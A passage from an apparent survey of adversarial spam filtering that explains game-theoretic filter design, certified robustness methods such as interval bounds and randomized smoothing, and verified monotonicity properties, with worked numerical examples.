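*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes a game in which the attacker first chooses how to change his messages or behaviour, and the defender then adjusts the classifier. Each knows the other's utility. In one example, a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. Spammers who control the computer can avoid the alarm by sending fewer, but they lose money on each email they give up. The defender can lower the limit, but will eventually flag ordinary users. The game ends when neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

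This approach is more useful for choosing which features to measure than for catching the next message. In simulations, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that a feature that works well at first may be of little use once the attacker has adapted. An operator could, for example, use the calculation to check whether a blocklist would stay useful before paying to maintain it. The finding supports Facebook's preference for signals that are expensive to change. However, the main case study was about dishonest loan applications, and the cost of improving an applicant's profile is easier to estimate than the cost of rewording an advertisement.

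In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the filter move first and the spammer respond. This is closer to the position of a mail service, whose filter is already running when spammers test it. In the three-word example, if the filter delivers even one combination that contains "pills", most pill spammers can switch to it. Blocking every message with "pills" stops the 6% of legitimate mail that mentions pills, a loss of 0.06 × 11 = 0.66, but avoids a loss of up to 0.80 × 2 = 1.60 from spam. The operator therefore does best to block them all, and a spammer who knows this gains nothing from adding "lunch".

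Brückner and Scheffer's own model lets the sender change every word's value by any amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. In its simplest version, his best reply lowers a message's score by

t × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where the w's are the filter's weights and t measures how cheaply he can make changes. Suppose t is 0.05. If a filter puts a weight of 10 on one word, the sender can lower the score by 5. If it puts a weight of 1 on each of ten words, he can lower it by only 0.5, although a spam containing all ten still scores 10. The model therefore favours filters that spread their evidence over many words. Lowd and Meek's maxent filter had the opposite problem, because a few very large weights made it easy to attack.

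The evaluation used real changes in email over time instead of simulated disguises. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 200 spams and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each of four collections, then tested them on later mail, which in one collection covered almost three years. Their best version did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It needed much more computing time, and its advantage shrank as the training set grew, so a large mail service with millions of training messages might gain little. The spammers who sent the later mail weren't responding to these particular filters, and some of the spam would have changed even if no filter had existed.

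Mail services don't publish their filters, so it is pessimistic to assume that the sender sees every weight. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied the alternative, in which each side moves without seeing the other's choice.

### Swapping one word for another

In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the sender can change a word's value by a fraction, but a real spammer either writes "money" or doesn't. He can also replace "money" with "cash", which hardly affects the sales pitch. A penalty based on the number of changed words counts this as two changes, one removal and one addition. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, grouped words that could replace each other and reduced the penalty for swaps within a group. This considerably lowered their simulated spammer's penalties,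 so he could disguise more of his messages.

This revealed a problem with keeping only the most informative words, which designers often do partly because a filter with too many features may learn chance patterns in its training data. If they keep "money" but drop "cash" because it is rarer, the spammer can switch to "cash", which the filter doesn't measure. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on Enron email, using between 5 and 1,000 features. The best number of features was generally higher under attack than on unaltered mail.

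They proposed two remedies. The simpler one merges each group into a single feature, so that the filter checks for "money or cash". The other is a Stackelberg game in which the filter commits first and many spammers reply. It treats each spam in the training data as some spammer's ideal message. Each spammer can send only a limited number of test messages and will depart only so far from his ideal. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers sorted the spammers into 100 groups and planned against one representative of each.

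The game-based filter had lower error rates than Brückner and Scheffer's on Enron mail, Ling-Spam and a set of web advertisements. Merging features often worked well on the Enron mail but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The attackers in the main comparisons could send only five or ten test messages, far fewer than the thousands in Lowd and Meek's experiments. In the published tests on the number of features, the groups consisted of spellings that differed by up to two letters, so they would miss new code words.

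A later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), returns to a kind of retraining, but uses it to anticipate attacks. The program attacks the current filter, adds the successful disguises to the training data, retrains the filter and attacks it again. It works with any learning method and almost any simulated attacker. If the process settles down, it minimises an upper limit on the filter's loss on the training data against that attacker. Li and Vorobeychik also report that the method tolerates some errors in the attacker model. Unlike ordinary retraining, it doesn't have to wait for users to receive the spam, but it learns only from attacks that the simulation can produce.

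None of these papers reports that a mail service used its method. Brückner and Scheffer came closest, with messages from an email provider and some funding from the company STRATO AG, but they describe only tests on stored mail. Services may use such methods without publishing them. Gmail's RETVec is built to handle misspellings, but Google's published design doesn't calculate which disguise a spammer would choose or what the spammer would give up by using it. An operator can also wait a few hours and see the spammer's actual reply in users' reports.

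## Proofs of robustness for text classifiers

Dalvi and colleagues' filter works well only if the spammer replies roughly as its designers expect. A *certificate* removes the need to predict his reply. It is a mathematical proof that a classifier f gives the same answer for a message x and for every message in a defined set S(x) of altered versions:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

The proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how he searches the set. A test gives weaker assurance, because an attack can fail even when a way past the filter exists.

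A certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for one message and its altered versions, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test messages that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. A message without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the method may have failed to find a proof that exists.

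### Bounding every choice of synonyms

Suppose S(x) contains every version of a message x that the sender can make by swapping words for listed synonyms. Robustness is easy to prove for a filter that adds up one weight per word, because the lowest score in S(x) is the sum of the lowest weights available for each word. If that sum is above the spam threshold, the filter marks every version in S(x) as spam.

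This shortcut fails for neural networks, where the effect of one word can depend on the others. Checking every combination of words is infeasible. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight substitutes for each word of a film review, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions.

They used *interval bound propagation*, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of one value at a time. For example, an invented network might turn each word into a single number: 3 for "cheap", 2 for "inexpensive", 4 for "pills" and 3 for "tablets". If an attacker can swap synonyms in the message "cheap pills", the first number lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 3 and 4. The next layer computes their sum and their difference, and the score is the total of those two results.

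- The sum lies between 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7.
- The difference lies between 2 − 4 = −2 and 3 − 3 = 0.
- The score lies between 5 − 2 = 3 and 7 + 0 = 7.

The lower bound of 3 proves that a filter blocking everything above 2.5 will block all four versions of the message, without checking each one. Their actual scores are 6, 6, 4 and 4. The bound is too pessimistic because no choice of words gives both the lowest sum and the lowest difference. With a threshold of 3.5, the filter would still block all four versions, but this method couldn't prove it.

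The slack grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues kept it small by training the network to minimise a mixture of its ordinary error and its worst-case bound. Their best network classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% for a normally trained one, but they could prove that it was right on every allowed version of 74.2% of the test reviews. An automated search for damaging substitutions cut the normally trained network's accuracy to 7.9%. In one case, changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" made that network judge the review positive.

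Training on randomly altered reviews, which resembles the retraining in earlier experiments, was much less effective. The search still reduced accuracy to 35.2%, because four random versions of each review are a tiny sample of the 10³¹ possible versions.

Jia and colleagues also considered treating all similar words as one, much as Li and Vorobeychik merged interchangeable words into a single feature. But this would have grouped words together even if they were linked only through a chain of similar words. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

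*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extended the interval method to changed characters. But the method doesn't work well on large networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), its bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use on BERT, a widely used language model. That paper uses a different method and reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, but only against word substitutions.

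### Voting on fragments of a message

In *randomized smoothing*, the filter makes many copies of a message, blanks out randomly chosen words in each, classifies every copy and takes a vote. One copy of "buy cheap pills online today" might read "buy ___ pills ___ today". The method does not require looking inside the network.

An attacker who replaces a word affects only the copies in which that word is still visible. If a message has n words and each copy shows s of them, the share of copies that show at least one of d replaced words is

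Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Suppose a spam has 100 words, each copy shows 10, and 95% of the copies vote "spam". If the attacker replaces three words, Δ is 27.3%. Even if every affected copy changes its vote, at least 67.7% still vote "spam". The majority is safe against five replacements, but not against six, when the guaranteed share falls to 47.2%.

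The filter can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

Blanking random words protects a filter against replaced words but not against added ones, so it doesn't cover padding. Deleting random words instead does. "Buy cheap pills" and "buy cheap pills lunch" can both shrink to "cheap pills", so the votes on the two messages overlap. If the filter deletes each word with probability p, all r added words disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, and those copies vote exactly as copies of the original would. With p = 0.9, a unanimous vote survives six added words, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the copies are unaffected, but a seventh word could change the result.

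The same approach gives certificates for *edit distance*, the number of words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one message into another. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, improved these certificates by deleting a larger share of the words in longer messages, which usually have more to spare. They tested their filters on 2,378 emails from a SpamAssassin collection that averages 228 words per email. The table gives the average number of word changes that each filter's certificates covered, counting wrongly classified emails as zero.

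| Filter | Changes covered | Accuracy on unaltered email | Average certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | none | 98.02% | – |
| Blanks 90% of words | replacements | 97.65% | 5.09 |
| Deletes 90% of words | additions, deletions, replacements | 97.81% | 5.03 |
| AdaptDel | additions, deletions, replacements | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| AdaptDel+, with deletion rates tuned by message length | additions, deletions, replacements | 96.93% | 12.35 |

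The loss of accuracy on spam is small. In another test, each copy kept only about 11 words of a typical email, and the vote was still right 97.69% of the time, probably because most of the spam in this collection has warning signs throughout. On film reviews, which were harder, AdaptDel+ certified an average of only 2.77 changes and reduced accuracy from 93.48% to 88.06%.

Voting takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each email to reach a decision and another 4,000 to certify it. With AdaptDel+, this took about 1.9 seconds per email on a data-centre graphics processor. If a vote without a certificate takes a fifth of that time, voting on the 14 billion spam messages that Gmail reportedly blocks each day would require about 60,000 such processors running continuously.

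Voting methods can also give false certificates on newer models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested two of these methods on three *mixture-of-experts* language models, which send each word through a few of many small subnetworks. On short film-review sentences, standard attacks broke between 33% and 39% of the certificates by finding a permitted change that altered the answer. The researchers blame the switching between subnetworks. Their own method also checks which subnetworks an altered text could reach. This reduced the share of broken certificates to between 0% and 12%, but the method certified only 22% to 64% of texts, compared with 86% to 96% for the voting methods. The tests used only 100 sentences.

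Switching may not be the whole explanation. The counting argument for voting holds regardless of what happens inside the model, but it could not certify even one change here, because these filters blanked out only 20% of the words and a replaced word was still visible in about 80% of the copies. The certificates therefore also relied on an estimate of how often the model would give a particular answer on copies that showed an altered word. An attacker chooses the word after the estimate is made, and may choose one that makes it wrong.

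### Twelve words and a spammer

An average of 12 certified changes looks small compared with the padding experiments, in which spammers needed to add as few as nine words after sending tens of thousands of test messages, and well over a hundred without sending any. It is even smaller compared with a complete rewrite of an advertisement.

The certificates look stronger when measured by the number of messages in S(x). For at least half of the test emails, AdaptDel+ gave the correct label and a certificate covering more than 10⁷² messages. The number is so large because each added word can be any word in the vocabulary and can go anywhere in the message, but a message with 100 added words is still outside the set.

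Certifying more added words means showing the classifier less of the message. For a unanimous vote to survive 100 added words, p¹⁰⁰ has to exceed one half, so the filter has to delete about 99.3% of the words. Each copy of an average email then keeps one or two words. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it has to allow for every copy containing an added word voting the way the spammer wants.

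Even with a larger S(x), the spammer could start from a different message. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers measure certified accuracy on test examples, while an attacker can choose new inputs for which no certificate exists. If the filter already accepts a new advertisement, a certificate for it would not help block it, and might even prove that the filter will keep accepting it after small changes.

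### What a spam filter would have to prove

The guarantee a mail service wants has no starting message in it:

for every text t, if t carries the payload, the filter blocks t.

A filter that blocks everything meets this condition, so the service also needs a guarantee that the filter delivers all or nearly all texts that don't carry the payload.

Proving either one requires a definition of "carries the payload" that is precise enough to use in a proof. An informal argument suggests that writing this definition is nearly the whole problem. If a programmer could write a test P that correctly decides whether any text would sell the pills, the service could use P as its filter and wouldn't need to learn one from examples. If P is wrong about some texts, the proof covers the texts that P counts as advertisements rather than the texts that would sell the pills. For example, a programmer can easily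 prove that a filter blocks every message containing both "Viagra" and a link, but the proof doesn't apply to messages that spell the word "V1agra".

This difficulty is smaller for other kinds of software. A sorted list, for example, has the same items as the original, arranged in order. That definition takes one line, while a fast sorting program may take hundreds, so a proof that the program meets the definition tells its users something new. A definition of spam, however, seems to be about as complicated as the filter itself.

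Some researchers who work on certificates acknowledge part of this. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to synonyms as necessary but not sufficient for a model that understands language.

A good objection to the argument is that the definition of the payload could be slow and expensive, such as the verdict of a panel of readers or a very large language model, while the filter is small and fast. A proof that the two always agree would then be valuable. But readers can't judge every possible text, and a language model can make mistakes, which a filter proven to agree with it would repeat. The proof would also have to cover every text for two networks at once, and interval bounds are already too loose for one network the size of BERT.

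A defender could also block something that every payload of a certain kind needs. If a pill advertisement can't make a sale without a link to a shop, a filter that blocks every link to an unapproved site provably stops such advertisements, however the spammer words them. But it also blocks legitimate messages, such as a friend's recommendation with a link to a new restaurant. Narrowing the rule to allow these messages requires specifying how they differ from spam, which is the original problem. The rule also doesn't stop share promotions, which need no link.

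Some payloads are easier to define than others. If a phisher wants his email to appear to come from a bank's exact domain, a mail service can check the digital signature and ignore the text. Abuse is among the hardest to define, because new code words would soon make even a correct definition outdated.

### Properties that hold for every input

Chen and colleagues found a way to prove something useful about every possible input without defining the payload. Their classifiers examine measurements of a Twitter account or a web link, such as the number of followers, and not the wording of a message. Each property limits what an attacker can gain from a particular kind of change:

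- *Monotonicity*: the spam score never falls when a chosen feature rises, or never rises when it does.
- *Stability*: changing a cheap feature moves the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- *High confidence*: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an account is spam, changing any one cheap feature can't get it accepted.
- *Redundancy*: to reverse such a confident decision, the attacker has to change cheap features from at least two different groups.
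- *Small neighbourhood*: slight changes to any number of features move the score only slightly.

To decide which changes were cheap for spammers, the researchers collected 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers. The researchers therefore required that a longer name never lower the spam score and that more followers never raise it. To lower the score through either feature, a spammer has to buy a more expensive account. The researchers classed eight features as cheap to change, including the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links.

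Their classifier is a list of rules, each of which adds a fixed amount to the score when its conditions hold. There is no end to the accounts somebody might create, but the conditions can be true or false in only a finite number of combinations. This lets a program called a solver search all of them for a violation. Training goes as follows:

1. The program adds a small set of rules to improve accuracy.
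2. The solver looks for two accounts that violate one of the properties.
3. If it finds a pair, the program adds a constraint that rules the pair out, and retrains the classifier under all the constraints so far.
4. When the solver proves that no such pair exists, the program adds more rules and starts again.

In an invented example, one rule adds 0.5 to the spam score of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. Another adds 2.0 for accounts with at least 5,000 followers that put links in most of their tweets. The solver finds two link-heavy accounts that differ only in having 2,000 and 6,000 followers. The larger account scores 1.5 higher, so a spammer could look less suspicious by using the smaller, cheaper one. The program therefore requires the second rule to add no more than the first, which fixes this pair and every other pair that triggers the same rules. Retraining might then set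 both amounts to 1.2.

The procedure always ends, but it can end without finding a classifier that meets all the constraints. In the tests, it found one each time. The table compares some of the results with those of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees.

| Task and classifier | Spam caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, XGBoost without guarantees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Accounts, all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
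| Links, XGBoost without guarantees | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Links, high confidence property | 97.6% | 5.4% |

With all five properties, the classifier missed 184 of every 1,000 spam accounts instead of 130, an increase of over 40%. The account classifiers took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with a minute for XGBoost. On links, the high confidence property more than tripled the false positives. But leaving out the features that attackers can easily change was much worse. A tree-based classifier of the same size that used only the harder-to-change features caught 79.9% of spam links.

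These proofs cover unseen inputs, which certificates for individual messages can't, but the properties are narrower than their names suggest. The high confidence property allows a change to only one easily changed feature, yet a spammer who posts a few harmless tweets changes both his number of tweets and the share that contain links. Those features belong to different groups, so the redundancy property doesn't protect the decision either. The stability property allowed the account score to move by 8. If the score is the log-odds of spam, that is enough to take an account from 98% to under 2%.

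The method is best suited to features that take money or time to change and whose higher values consistently suggest the same class, such as the number of followers or the age of an account. A mail service could probably apply it to the age and complaint record of a sender's domain. Words are a poor fit because attackers can change them freely and most can appear in both spam and legitimate mail.

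### Filters that added words cannot fool

Designers can still use monotonicity against good words. If a filter checks only which words are present, and no word has a negative weight, adding any number of words to any message can't lower its score. Voting couldn't certify 100 added words without discarding nearly the whole email, because its proof used no information about the classifier. The proof for a monotonic filter takes one line, because the designer controls how the classifier may use each word. Chen and colleagues mention a malware detector built on this principle to stop attackers from hiding malicious code among harmless content.

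The drawback of a monotone filter is that it cannot count innocent words in a message's favour. For example, Graham's weights for "sorry" and "very" are negative, and the monotone filter sets them to zero. Those words then no longer offset "valuable" and "investment", either in a message that also contains "madam" or in a friend's email that contains only the other four words.

| Message | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
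|---|---|---|
| Spam, with "madam" | 3.76 | 7.92 |
| Friend's email, without "madam" | −0.84 | 3.33 |

At Graham's threshold of 2.20, the ordinary filter handles both messages correctly, but the monotone filter blocks the friend's message. Raising the monotone filter's threshold to 4 lets that message through, but it also lets through a spam whose only scored words are "valuable" and "investment". That spam scores 3.33 on both filters, so the ordinary filter, still at 2.20, blocks it.

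How much this reduces accuracy depends on the features and the type of classifier. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Twitter accounts, a monotone version of XGBoost caught 86.7% of spam with 2.7% false positives, and the ordinary version caught only slightly more spam. A linear classifier with no negative weights, which is closer to a filter that adds up word weights, caught only 70.1%. The researchers had chosen monotone features that already had a natural direction, so the loss could be larger for words. Ignoring good words also reduced accuracy in Jorgensen and colleagues' tests.

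A monotone filter also doesn't protect against a spammer who removes words, and disguising a word has the same effect as removing it. Jia and colleagues cite a 2006 method by Globerson and Roweis for training linear classifiers to withstand deleted features. If the spammer removes k words and adds as many as he likes, a monotone filter's score falls by at most the sum of the k largest weights in the message.

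In the example, removing "madam" lowers the spam's score by 4.595 points to 3.33, below the new threshold of 4. The spam then contains the same scored words as the friend's email, so no filter that uses only those words can block one and deliver the other.
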